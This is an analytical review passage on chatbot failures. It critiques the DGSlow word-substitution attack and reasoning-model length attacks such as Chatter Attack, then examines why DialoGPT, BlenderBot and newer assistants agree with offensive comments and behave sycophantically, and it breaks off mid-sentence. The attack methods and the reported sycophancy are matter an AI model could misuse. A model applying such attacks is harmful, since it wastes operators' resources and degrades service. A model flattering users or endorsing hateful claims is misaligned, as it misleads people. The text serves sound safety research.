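Current models accept much longer contexts, but they still become inconsistent in long conversations. In *OSPD* (2026), a study of training methods that keep a model in character, every method deteriorated faster once a dialogue passed 60 turns, and the models began to contradict statements from more than 40 turns earlier. *OSPD* attributes this to the limited context window. That explanation is doubtful unless the tests used a short limit or very long turns, because 60 turns of 100 tokens each come to 6,000 tokens, which most current models can process at once. Other contradictions clearly came from the source material. If it described a character as both cautious and impulsive, the model sometimes switched between the two within a single dialogue.

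Spoken dialogue models make similar mistakes. *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (2025) sorts low-scoring answers into several types, including those where the model says it doesn't remember, answers from the wrong earlier utterance, or uses general knowledge even though the conversation contained the information it needed. If the model says it doesn't remember, the user can repeat the information. The other two errors sound like ordinary answers, so only someone who remembers the earlier turn will know they are wrong.

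## Word substitutions that make replies longer and less relevant

DGSlow is an attack that replaces a few words in a user's message so that the chatbot's reply becomes longer and has less in common with a human one. Li, Li and colleagues presented it in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It is a white-box attack, but the attacker can change only the current message, not the persona or the conversation history.

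Li and colleagues see this restriction as the main difficulty. They think altering one message barely harms the reply because the unchanged history also shapes it. This is plausible, since even the small transformer that Sankar and colleagues tested made some use of earlier turns. But Li and colleagues never repeated an attack with the history removed, so they did not measure how much the history protects the reply. To address the difficulty, they attacked the reply's length as well as its content.

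### Why the attack aims at length

Earlier attacks on text models mostly go after accuracy. Li and colleagues adapted four of them to dialogue: FD, HotFlip, TextBugger and UAT. All four look for changes that make the reference reply less probable, and they find them with the gradient of a loss *L*. If an attacker swaps a word with vector *e* for one with vector *e′*, the loss changes by roughly

$$(e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e L$$

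One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, and a single dot product then estimates the effect of substituting any given word from the vocabulary. The estimate is rough because it is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is not a small change.

These attacks had little effect on DialoGPT, whose BLEU score on Blended Skill Talk fell from 14.54 with unaltered messages to between 13.74 and 14.49 after the four attacks. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) similarly reports that modern translation models were only slightly vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

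Length is an easier target because the model can end the reply at any step, so a small change in the end token's probability has a cumulative effect. If every step ended the reply with the same probability *p*, the mean length would be 1/*p*. DGSlow raised DialoGPT's average reply on Blended Skill Talk from 16.05 to 25.54 tokens, which under this simplifying assumption corresponds to a drop in *p* from about 6.2% to 3.9%. The share of replies longer than 40 tokens would rise from about 8% to 20%.

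A small change in the network's output is enough for this to happen. The network computes token probabilities from raw scores, called logits. If the end token's logit drops by about 0.5 and the others stay the same, *p* falls by the required amount. In a real model, *p* varies within a reply, because a reply is much more likely to end after a full stop than in the middle of a phrase. Under greedy or beam search, lowering the end token's probability has no effect until another continuation overtakes it.

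Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already used the end token against translation models in *NMTSloth*. Their attack lowers the probability of the end token at every position, along with that of the token the model originally chose there. This is meant to push the model off its usual translation, which would have ended naturally. In their opening example, adding one letter to a German word raised a translator's response time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. NMTSloth can also put arbitrary words into a sentence, as in "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?" Li and colleagues wanted the altered messages to read naturally and keep their meaning.

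### Two losses and one gradient

DGSlow tries to minimize two losses. One is the log-likelihood of the reference reply *y* in context *x*, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. The attack alters the message to reduce this sum, which training increases by adjusting the network.

The other loss concerns the end token:

$$L_{\text{eos}} = \sum_t \Big( \ell_t^{\text{end}} - \sum_w p_t(w)\, \ell_t^{w} \Big)$$

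Here ℓ is a logit, and the inner sum is the probability-weighted average logit at step *t*. The loss is low when the end token's logit is well below those of the tokens the model is likely to choose. Li and colleagues add a penalty to the loss if the altered message differs too much from the original.

The two aims can conflict. "I don't know" may have nothing in common with the reference reply, but it is short. Li and colleagues therefore compute a gradient for each loss, *g*_ll for the likelihood and *g*_stop for the end token with its penalty, and search for the weights, adding up to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two gradients the solution is

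$$\alpha_{\text{ll}} = \frac{g_{\text{stop}}\cdot(g_{\text{stop}}-g_{\text{ll}})}{\lVert g_{\text{stop}}-g_{\text{ll}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{stop}} = 1-\alpha_{\text{ll}}$$

with both weights kept between zero and one. If *g*_ll is (1, 0) and *g*_stop is (0, 2), the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4). Its dot product with either gradient is 0.8, so a small step against it reduces both losses by the same amount. A plain sum of the two would have reduced the end-token loss four times as much.

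DGSlow uses the combined gradient only to decide which words to replace first, not to choose their replacements. It ranks the words by the average of each word's gradient components. This average is a rough guide to a word's importance, because large positive and negative components cancel out.

### How DGSlow chooses and checks words

After picking a word, the attack hides it and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to generate 50 replacements that fit the sentence. It removes antonyms using WordNet, a database of word meanings. It keeps a remaining candidate only if automatic checks show that the word adds no grammatical errors and that the changed message's sentence vector has a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with that of the original.

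The attack sends the surviving messages to the chatbot and scores each one by

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{length of the reply}}{\sum_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A message scores well if it draws a long reply and makes the tokens of the reference reply improbable. Two messages go on to the next round, in which the attack replaces another word. After five rounds, at most five words differ from the original. Li and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 queries.

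In some rounds DGSlow keeps the two best messages, and in others it keeps two at random to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. Li and colleagues call this search adaptive. In round *t* of *T*, it chooses at random if

$$\frac{(t-1)\,e^{\,q-1}}{T-1} > 0.5$$

where *q* is the candidates' average similarity to the original message. But the similarity check already guarantees that *q* is above 0.7, and it can't exceed 1. With *T* set to 5, as in the main experiments, the formula therefore always selects the best candidates in the first three rounds and random ones in the last two. The search follows a fixed schedule, whatever the candidates look like.

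The checks miss some changes of meaning. In one published example, the user's "I eat pretty much only fish" becomes "I take pretty much only fish". If the meaning of a message has changed, a different reply may be appropriate.

### Success rates on three small models

Li and colleagues attacked small versions of DialoGPT (117 million parameters), BART (139 million) and T5 (60 million). They mention PersonaGPT and BlenderBot as examples of dialogue models but did not attack either. The attack might well have affected BlenderBot differently because of its minimum reply length.

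The tests used 100 conversations of five to eight turns from each of four datasets. An attack counts as successful if the altered message stays above the similarity threshold of 0.7 and the average of the reply's BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores falls. The table gives reply lengths in tokens and success rates in percent. "Best older attack" is whichever of the four accuracy-based attacks did best in that test.

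| Dataset | Model | Length, unaltered | Length, DGSlow | Best older attack | NMTSloth | DGSlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Skill Talk | DialoGPT | 16.05 | 25.54 | 39.29 | 55.36 | 71.43 |
| | BART | 14.94 | 23.50 | 29.14 | 42.45 | 48.00 |
| | T5 | 14.14 | 28.69 | 27.43 | 48.57 | 57.14 |
| PersonaChat | DialoGPT | 15.22 | 25.72 | 56.67 | 66.67 | 70.00 |
| | BART | 13.65 | 31.94 | 61.21 | 95.69 | 96.55 |
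| | T5 | 13.12 | 32.17 | 43.10 | 87.93 | 90.33 |
| ConvAI2 | DialoGPT | 12.38 | 28.54 | 42.86 | 61.90 | 64.29 |
| | BART | 10.64 | 23.84 | 34.90 | 52.35 | 56.61 |
| | T5 | 13.25 | 22.32 | 30.20 | 51.68 | 53.02 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | DialoGPT | 14.47 | 24.72 | 52.73 | 65.45 | 69.81 |
| | BART | 14.69 | 34.28 | 70.49 | 86.89 | 98.36 |
| | T5 | 15.20 | 38.82 | 47.54 | 90.16 | 94.16 |

DGSlow had the highest success rate in all 12 tests and made replies 1.6 to 2.6 times as long. Its lead over NMTSloth is much less certain than its lead over the older attacks, because the gap is under six percentage points in nine of the 12 tests and the samples seem to have been small. All six success rates for DialoGPT on ConvAI2 are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that the test covered only 42 messages. If so, DGSlow succeeded on 27 of them and NMTSloth on 26. DGSlow's largest lead over NMTSloth was on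 Blended Skill Talk, where it seems to have succeeded on 40 of 56 messages and NMTSloth on 31, a difference that could still be chance.

One of the NMTSloth figures also contradicts the definition of success. Against BART on PersonaChat, NMTSloth has a success rate of 95.69%, but its altered messages average only 0.58 in similarity to the originals. If almost 96% of them had passed the 0.7 threshold, the average would be above 0.6. Li and colleagues may not have applied the threshold to NMTSloth, in which case the table understates DGSlow's lead.

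To find out which parts of DGSlow matter, they ran reduced versions of it against BART. These are some of the success rates:

| Version | Blended Skill Talk | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps random candidates | 30.29 | 61.21 | 30.87 | 52.46 |
| Keeps the longest replies, end-token loss only | 46.29 | 85.69 | 48.99 | 86.89 |
| Full DGSlow | 48.00 | 96.55 | 56.61 | 98.36 |

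Most of the improvement over random choice comes from keeping the messages that get the longest replies. The combined gradient, the two-part score and the search schedule together add 2 to 11 points.

### What a control would have shown

Li and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so any fall in the average score counts as a success, however small. On Empathetic Dialogues, DGSlow succeeded against DialoGPT 69.81% of the time, but BLEU fell only from 9.24 to 8.93. NMTSloth succeeded 65.45% of the time on the same test, yet the average of the three scores rose from 11.25 to 11.73. If both averages cover the same conversations, the minority of replies that improved must have gained more in total than the others lost.

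The success rate is also a poor measure of the size of the damage. When Li and colleagues kept five candidates per round instead of one, the BLEU score after the attack fell from 13.06 to 9.03, but the success rate rose only from 46.98% to 49.32%. Chen and colleagues had used a stricter rule for translation. They compared the increase in output length with the natural variation in output length among inputs of the same length, and tested how many attacks still succeeded as they required the increase to be a larger multiple of that variation.

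The study needed a control that used harmless random paraphrases, with as many words changed as in DGSlow's edits and the same checks applied. Replies often change after harmless edits, as Niu and Bansal had found with older models. A changed reply has roughly an even chance of sharing fewer words with the reference than the original reply, so if random paraphrases changed 80% of the replies, about 40% of the paraphrases would count as successful attacks.

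The version that keeps random candidates is the closest to such a control, although it still uses the gradient to decide which words to replace. On all four datasets, it reached more than half of the full attack's success rate. DGSlow does have a real effect on BART, since it beats random choice by 18 to 46 points, but it would probably achieve much of its success rate without any clever search. Li and colleagues published no such comparison for DialoGPT, so the attack's success rates of 64% to 71% on that model are hard to interpret.

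A fair control would also allow the same number of attempts. DGSlow can try hundreds of messages and keep the one that best lengthens the reply and lowers the likelihood of the reference reply. Choosing the best of several hundred random paraphrases by the same criteria would also turn up some bad replies, and comparing them with DGSlow's would show how much the gradient contributes.

The transfer results have the same problem. Li and colleagues took messages designed to fool one model and sent them to the other two, using Empathetic Dialogues. They report success rates between 47% and 67% and conclude that the attack transfers well. But messages designed for DialoGPT hardly changed T5's scores. BLEU went from 7.73 to 7.70, ROUGE-L from 11.31 to 11.28 and METEOR from 10.34 to 10.33. The success rate was 47.27%, about what we would expect if the attack changed T5's replies without making them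 worse on average.

The longer replies are better evidence of transfer. The same messages raised T5's average reply length from 15.20 to 23.89 tokens, while the accuracy-based attacks, aimed directly at T5, raised it only to about 17. The evidence is weaker for BART. Transferred messages brought its replies to about 25 tokens, but the accuracy-based attacks, which are not designed to lengthen replies, brought them to between 20 and 22.

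### Whether longer replies are worse replies

Some of the drop in scores comes from the added length itself, though Li and colleagues take it as proof that longer replies are also less accurate. Suppose the reference is "i have two dogs" and the chatbot gives exactly this reply. If it then adds a ten-word question about the user's pets, only 4 of its 14 words match the reference, although the reply may be more engaging.

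The three scores did not fall by the same amount, which fits this explanation. On Empathetic Dialogues, DGSlow cut T5's BLEU score almost in half, from 7.73 to 4.02, but METEOR fell only from 10.34 to 9.91. METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference a reply covers than to how much other text the reply contains. The longer replies seem to have covered about as much of the reference as before, while adding other text.

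One of the three DialoGPT examples that Li and colleagues print shows clear damage. Under attack, DialoGPT's reply to the message about eating only fish includes the sentence "My parents are over meaning feet." In another example, DialoGPT answers a question about food sensibly but then adds an unrelated remark from its persona about chatting on IRC.

In the third example, the attack arguably improved the reply. The user describes how to cook salmon. DialoGPT's normal reply is that it isn't a big fish fan, although it had earlier said that it loves fish. When the attack changes "Sear it with some rosemary" to "Cook it with little rosemary", DialoGPT replies that this sounds wonderful, asks about side dishes and mentions asparagus fried in olive oil. The new reply is longer, stays on topic and doesn't contradict the earlier message. Li and colleagues did not have human raters judge the replies,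 so it is unclear how many of their other successful attacks had a similar effect.

### Whether 25 tokens is a real cost

A reply of 25 tokens is not long. BlenderBot wrote replies nearly as long when its minimum length was switched on, and raters preferred them. Nine or ten extra tokens per reply cost the operator of a small model such as DialoGPT almost nothing.

Finding these substitutions may well take more computation than the longer replies add. A search that uses all 2,000 queries, with replies of at least 16 tokens, generates over 30,000 tokens to find one message that adds fewer than ten tokens to a reply. The attacker can run this search on a private copy of the model, but the message it finds is tailored to one persona and one conversation history. Sending more messages would be a better way to overload a chatbot.

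A length cap limits the damage only if it is close to the length of normal replies. In the simplified model with a constant *p*, a cap of 40 tokens reduces the attack's gain on Blended Skill Talk from 9.5 to about 5.5 tokens, but it also cuts off about 8% of normal replies. Replies would almost never reach a cap of 128 tokens.

Caps vary widely. For *LLMEffiChecker*, which extends NMTSloth to other kinds of language model, Feng, Han and colleagues (2022) collected the configuration files of 20,543 public models and found that most caps were above 300 tokens. If a configuration gives no cap, Hugging Face's library uses 20 tokens. For a decoder-only model this includes the context, so even a fairly short conversation leaves no room for a reply. Anyone testing DialoGPT has to choose a cap, and that choice affects how much an attack can achieve.

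Chen and colleagues argue that a low cap is impractical for translation. In a collection of United Nations documents translated from Chinese to Russian, the median sentence had 42 tokens and the longest had 180, so a cap of 42 would leave about half of them incomplete. Most of the translation systems they examined allowed between 500 and 600 tokens, so an attack could make the output much longer than a typical sentence. Small talk rarely needs long replies, so a chatbot's operator can set a much lower cap without losing much.

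### Length attacks on the models of 2025 and 2026

Current assistants produce much longer outputs, and reasoning models generate long reasoning before they answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit this. It distinguishes overthinking, in which the output stays on the task but runs far longer than is useful, from unbounded drift, in which the model loses the task or gets stuck in a loop. Reasoning models sometimes overthink without an attack, even on a sum like 2 + 3.

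Suppressing the end token lengthens some models' replies less than a newer attack does. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on three open reasoning models. On simple maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 normally used 424 tokens. Engorgio, an attack that suppresses the end token, raised this to 569. The paper's own attack raised it to 13,346, or 31.5 times the normal length, and raised output to about 3.3 times the normal length for QwQ-32b and 7.8 times for gpt-oss-20b.

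Miao and colleagues' attack adds 20 optimised tokens to the question so that the model begins its reasoning with a short phrase that expresses doubt, such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist", and then keeps reconsidering its work. They argue that this phrase is a better target than the end token because it is only a few tokens long, whereas suppressing the end token requires control over thousands of steps, and one unexpected token can undo the effect. They also optimise the added tokens so that later words such as "wait" direct more attention to the opening phrase, and so that the model remains uncertain about each next token.

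They support this with a theorem that resembles the 1/*p* calculation. Suppose the model produces the doubtful phrase with probability *P*, and afterwards the end token's probability never exceeds *q* at any step. As long as *q* is not so small that the length cap takes over, the expected length is at least

$$\frac{P}{2q}$$

The calculation is correct, but the theorem assumes that more attention to the phrase and more uncertainty make *q* smaller. That assumption has to be tested empirically, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

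The damage here is much greater than that of a long-winded reply from DialoGPT. The average response time on the simple maths problems rose from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds. When Miao and colleagues sent a test server 20 requests a minute, 10% of them attacks, unfinished requests piled up and ordinary users waited longer.

A length cap is also a less satisfactory defence for a reasoning model. It limits what the operator pays, but the answer comes at the end, so the user may not get one. On a harder set of maths problems, the attack reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because the model often reached the cap before giving a valid answer.

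Other defences helped only partly. On the simple maths problems, the most effective was an instruction to keep the reasoning brief, which reduced the attacked output from 13,346 to 5,088 tokens, still 12 times the normal length. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, most methods for shortening a model's reasoning are designed to save money in ordinary use, and few to withstand an attacker.

It is less clear how exposed commercial assistants are. Miao and colleagues tried a version of their attack that needs no gradients, and it produced replies up to 18.5 times the normal length. But this version still needs token probabilities, which an ordinary chat website doesn't show, and all three target models were open. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that research concentrates on a fairly small set of open text models, and that studies are hard to compare because they measure success differently.

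Assistants that act as agents, using tools or working with other models, can waste resources in ways that a cap on a single reply won't prevent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an attack that adds extra work to an agent's task while the final output still looks normal, and another in which a prompt copies itself from one agent to the next. An operator would have to track the resources used across the whole task, including every tool call and every message between agents, to notice either attack.

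## Why the models echo and endorse offensive messages

A user could get DialoGPT or BlenderBot to endorse something hateful by posting an offensive comment, without the model's weights or the many trial messages that DGSlow needs. The chatbot agreed with such comments in a fair share of cases because of how it had learned to reply.

### Imitation and copying

Training makes the replies that people actually wrote more probable. Suppose that a share *a* of the human replies to some kind of comment agree with it, and that the model gives agreeing replies a total probability of *q*. The part of the average loss that depends on *q* is

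$$-a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$$

and it is lowest at *q* = *a*. The model therefore learns to agree about as often as people did in the data. Whether the comment deserved agreement plays no part in the calculation.

Decoding can exaggerate the tendency to agree, because there are a few stock ways to agree and many ways to object. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of human replies agree and half of those open with the same three words. That opening accounts for 20% of all replies, while perhaps no opening used to object accounts for more than 2%. Sampling would reproduce the 40%, but a search for the most probable reply could end in agreement almost every time.

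These models also tend to copy their context. People who answer a message often reuse its words, so a model can learn that words already in the conversation are likely to occur again. Roller and colleagues give this as the reason filtering BlenderBot's training data would not make it safe. Even if the data is clean, a user can supply unsafe words during the conversation.

Roller and colleagues did not measure this copying, but Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They took 13 versions of newer open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and placed one sentence before each multiple-choice question. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no reason to choose B, yet it made B more probable. Its effect was between 50% and 100% as large as that of a sentence in which a professor says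 the answer is B. Even attributing the answer to a stranger who is almost always wrong raised its probability. The experiment tested answer letters rather than insults, but it shows that mentioning something can be enough to make a model more likely to choose it.

### DialoGPT's filters and release

Zhang and colleagues excluded whole forums from DialoGPT's training data and checked each reply against their blocklist, but they didn't check the message it answered. An abusive comment could therefore stay in the data if the reply contained nothing on the blocklist, even if that reply was "I agree".

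Zhang and colleagues warned that DialoGPT might agree with unethical, biased or offensive statements, or disagree with ethical ones. They gave research into such problems as a major reason for releasing it. Anyone could download the model without safeguards, but Microsoft did not release the decoding program and limited its demonstration with toxicity controls to invited users.

### BlenderBot's safety table

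Roller and colleagues had the 90M BlenderBot reply to contexts from Reddit and from ConvAI2, before and after fine-tuning on the crowdworker conversations. They checked its replies, and the replies people had written in the same contexts, with a list of unsafe words and with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of replies that each method flagged.

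| Source of the reply | Reddit, word list | Reddit, classifier | ConvAI2, word list | ConvAI2, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.9 | 18.5 | 0.32 | 3.8 |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 4.4 | 17.8 | 0.10 | 12.1 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.6 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

The classifier flagged 9.5% of the fine-tuned model's replies to Reddit contexts and 1.6% of its replies to ConvAI2 contexts. The weights were the same, so the sixfold difference comes from the context. Before fine-tuning, the rates differed only by a factor of about 1.5, with 17.8% flagged on Reddit and 12.1% on ConvAI2.

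Fine-tuning cut flagged replies by 87% on ConvAI2 contexts but by only 47% on Reddit contexts. The crowdworkers' conversations contained few insults, so the model may have learned from them how to answer polite messages but little about how to answer insults, and kept much of what it had learned from Reddit. If so, the 1.6% figure is a poor guide to how BlenderBot replies to a hostile user.

The results before fine-tuning also fit the explanation that the model imitates its training data. On Reddit contexts, the classifier flagged the model's replies almost as often as those of the people it had learned from. On ConvAI2 contexts, it flagged the model's replies three times as often as the crowdworkers', which suggests that the model reproduced patterns learned from Reddit even in polite conversation.

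Copying offensive words seems to explain little of the offensive output that remained after fine-tuning. For Reddit contexts, the word list flagged only 0.6% of replies, so at least 94% of the replies that the classifier flagged contained no listed word.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Reddit and ConvAI2 differ in subject and style as well as in politeness, so abusive messages may not account for the whole sixfold difference. The classifier also makes mistakes, and some of the 3.8% of crowdworkers' replies that it flagged may be false alarms, since the crowdworkers were told to avoid toxic language. Finally, the 90M model was trained on a less thoroughly filtered version of the Reddit data than the larger BlenderBots were.

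### Agreement with offensive comments

A reply can be harmful without containing offensive language, and the harm may be clear only when the reply is read with the message it answers. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the example of "I think so", which is harmless by itself but harmful as an answer to the claim that black people are all violent.

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied such replies with a dataset called ToxiChat. It used 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half chosen at random and half chosen because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. The 345M DialoGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger general text model, each added a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers per thread then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the earlier ones. A label counted if at least two of them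 chose it.

Reddit users had agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and 12.89% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that most users who object to an offensive comment don't answer it, so people who share the view are overrepresented among the replies. If so, the training data don't reflect what readers in general thought, and a model trained on likelihood can't correct for this because the data contain no replies from readers who scrolled past.

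DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, while humans were more than three times as likely. The difference may be smaller for the chatbots partly because about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context, and a nonsensical reply seldom agrees or disagrees with anything. The crowdworkers also found stance hard to judge. Their agreement with each other was 0.22 for stance overall and 0.18 for the chatbots' replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

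DialoGPT's blocklist seems to have reduced profanity. Only six of its 179 offensive replies (3.35%) contained profanity, compared with about 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users. DialoGPT also produced fewer offensive replies than GPT-3, which produced 389, but most of DialoGPT's could not have been caught by any list of bad words.

BlenderBot was not part of this first comparison. Baheti and colleagues tested it later on threads that ended in an offensive comment, and two raters judged the replies to 250 of them, with a third settling disagreements:

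| Model | Makes sense (%) | Agrees (%) | Disagrees (%) | Offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2 | 21.2 | 7.2 | 26.0 |
| BlenderBot (2.7B) | 91.2 | 26.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |

BlenderBot was half as offensive as DialoGPT but agreed more often. Many of its replies were friendly and began with phrases such as "I know right?" The difference in agreement is 12 replies out of 250, which could be due to chance. BlenderBot also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT, so it may have agreed more partly because more of its replies made sense and took a position.

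The last column understates the problem with BlenderBot. It agreed with the offensive comment in 65 threads, but the raters called only 34 of its replies offensive, so at least 31 of the agreeing replies were not rated offensive. In the Reddit data, by contrast, crowdworkers judged 90.7% of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive themselves. Counting only offensive replies could therefore make BlenderBot look like the safer model, because the count leaves out many replies that agree with an offensive comment.

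### What cleaner training data changes

Baheti and colleagues also fine-tuned DialoGPT on Reddit replies that a classifier had labelled safe, then compared it with the original model on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. According to their classifiers, offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but replies that agreed with the comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. The filtering had removed insults from the training data but left many replies that agreed politely.

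A version trained on replies that were both safe and neutral did better, with the classifier finding agreement in 9.0% of its replies. Human raters saw a smaller improvement, from 21.2% agreement for the original DialoGPT to 17.2%, and still judged 18.4% of the new model's replies offensive. Baheti and colleagues did not try to teach the model to object, because their classifier could confidently label only about 10,000 replies in 5 million threads as disagreement. The true number was probably higher, since the classifier was poor at recognising disagreement, which can be as indirect as a sarcastic "Oh really?" Even so, a chatbot that learns from Reddit has few clear examples of how to object.

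### DiaSafety

Sun and colleagues widened the question from agreement to other replies that are harmful only in context. Their dataset, DiaSafety, has about 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply in five categories:

- offending the user indirectly, for example by answering an accusation of trolling with "Aren't you?"
- ignoring a risk to the user's mental or physical health
- giving medical advice without the expertise
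- agreeing with a toxic statement
- expressing a biased opinion about a social group

They also defined a sixth category, opinions on sensitive topics, but collected no data for it because people differ so much on what is sensitive.

Sun and colleagues wanted only replies whose harm depended on the context, so they removed those that were offensive by themselves. They filtered the replies with a toxicity detector called Detoxify, then asked crowdworkers to check the rest without seeing the messages. Given only the replies, Detoxify later caught just 5.3% of the unsafe ones, which was almost inevitable because they had already used it as a filter. Google's Perspective API, which they had not used as a filter, caught 6.3%. Given the messages as well, Detoxify caught 58.5% but also flagged about 40% of the safe replies. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on DiaSafety caught 85.8% and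 flagged only 14% of the safe ones.

They then used their classifiers to test three chatbots in several sizes: BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Baidu's Plato-2. Each model generated ten replies to every message. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies, and its last column covers replies that Detoxify classified as offensive without the context.

| Model | Offends user | Ignores risk | Medical advice | Agrees with toxic statement | Biased opinion | Offensive by itself |
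|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small | 5.9 | 10.2 | 17.3 | 26.0 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| BlenderBot, medium | 4.5 | 9.2 | 14.7 | 45.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| BlenderBot, large | 9.0 | 7.2 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Plato-2, base | 8.6 | 19.4 | 35.3 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| Plato-2, large | 9.2 | 10.9 | 45.7 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| DialoGPT, small | 17.4 | 45.1 | 27.8 | 16.6 | 28.3 | 7.5 |
| DialoGPT, medium | 18.2 | 43.9 | 32.6 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 6.5 |
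| DialoGPT, large | 19.0 | 40.3 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 34.2 | 6.7 |

DialoGPT's replies seem fairly safe when judged alone, but much less safe when judged in context. In the category covering risks to the user, 40% to 45% of its replies ignored the risk. The messages came from a dataset built to provoke failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot would fail in ordinary use.

BlenderBot was the safest of the three overall, and its main weakness was agreeing with offensive messages. Sun and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training to express empathy. That is plausible, but the large DialoGPT, which had no such training, agreed more often than the large BlenderBot. Baheti and colleagues also found that DialoGPT agreed more often after they fine-tuned it on safe Reddit replies, without any empathy data. Polite training data in general may be enough to produce the effect,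 but determining the cause would require testing a BlenderBot trained without the empathy data.

Plato-2 agreed with offensive messages least often, but it most often wrote replies that were offensive by themselves. Sun and colleagues noticed that it sometimes merely quoted the insult from the user's message. The classifiers may have missed some of its agreement, because their training data included replies from BlenderBot and DialoGPT but none from Plato-2.

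### Sycophancy in current assistants

Current assistants tend to flatter users and adopt their views, a related weakness called sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects results from several studies. Some models matched the user's views more than 90% of the time. In another test, models replaced their first answer with the user's 58.2% of the time. Across several model families, models agreed with users' false claims 63.7% of the time on average, and models affirmed what users had done 49% to 51% more often than people did.

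These figures come from different tests and can't be combined into one rate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and points out that the research does not check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The measures can also confuse tone with substance. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), making human replies sound more receptive raised their sycophancy scores, although their conclusions stayed the same. BlenderBot's "I know right?" may likewise sometimes express friendliness rather than endorsement.

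None of the four figures measures agreement with hateful comments, so they don't show whether current assistants still agree with such comments as BlenderBot did. The closest result comes from a study described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), in which AI systems validated users' own actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. BlenderBot was also trained for empathy, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more sycophantic, especially towards users who express vulnerability.

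The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train the assistant to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer agreement, the assistant learns to agree. DialoGPT and BlenderBot 1 had no such training, so this cannot explain why they agreed with offensive comments. For current assistants, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls that evidence mostly observational.

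Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether preference training makes models sycophantic. They used three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The base model is trained only to predict text, instruction tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. On a test of how often a model validates users or avoids direct advice, the base models scored 41% to 53%. After instruction tuning they scored 75% to 84%, and preference training changed these scores by no more than 4 points. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after instruction tuning was 11.7 points, on a test of agreement with users' opinions, and it came from a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers and involves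 no human approval.

Yao and colleagues found that the answer depends on the kind of agreement. A claim in the prompt already swayed every base model, as we would expect from both imitation and copying. But when the user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept the answer, while the released models often dropped it. Most of the released models did so more than half the time on the questions where they had been least certain. This behaviour had already appeared after instruction tuning, before any preference training, which reduced it in one family of models.

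The two studies found different results for base models under pressure. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues' objections escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. A base model may keep its answer when an objection gives no reason, but still continue a well-argued wrong answer as it would continue any other text.

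Imitation therefore seems to be a large part of the cause in current open models too, although they imitate different material. DialoGPT learned from Reddit users, while instruction tuning uses curated answers, many of which now come from other AI systems. Those systems have usually had preference training, so a new model may pick up by imitation a habit that an older one learned from human approval. Yang and colleagues could not rule this out. All the models in their study were small, and most developers don't release the intermediate versions that outsiders would need to repeat the test on a larger one.

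## Inoffensive messages that trigger offensive replies

An operator can reduce echoing by checking each message and refusing to answer the offensive ones. This doesn't help if the chatbot answers a harmless question about politics or a film with an insult. The message contains nothing offensive for a filter to detect, and blocking it would also block everyone who asks the same question in good faith.

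Finding such messages is a search problem. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *x* the user's message, and *r* a classifier that gives offensive text a 1 and other text a 0. The attacker wants

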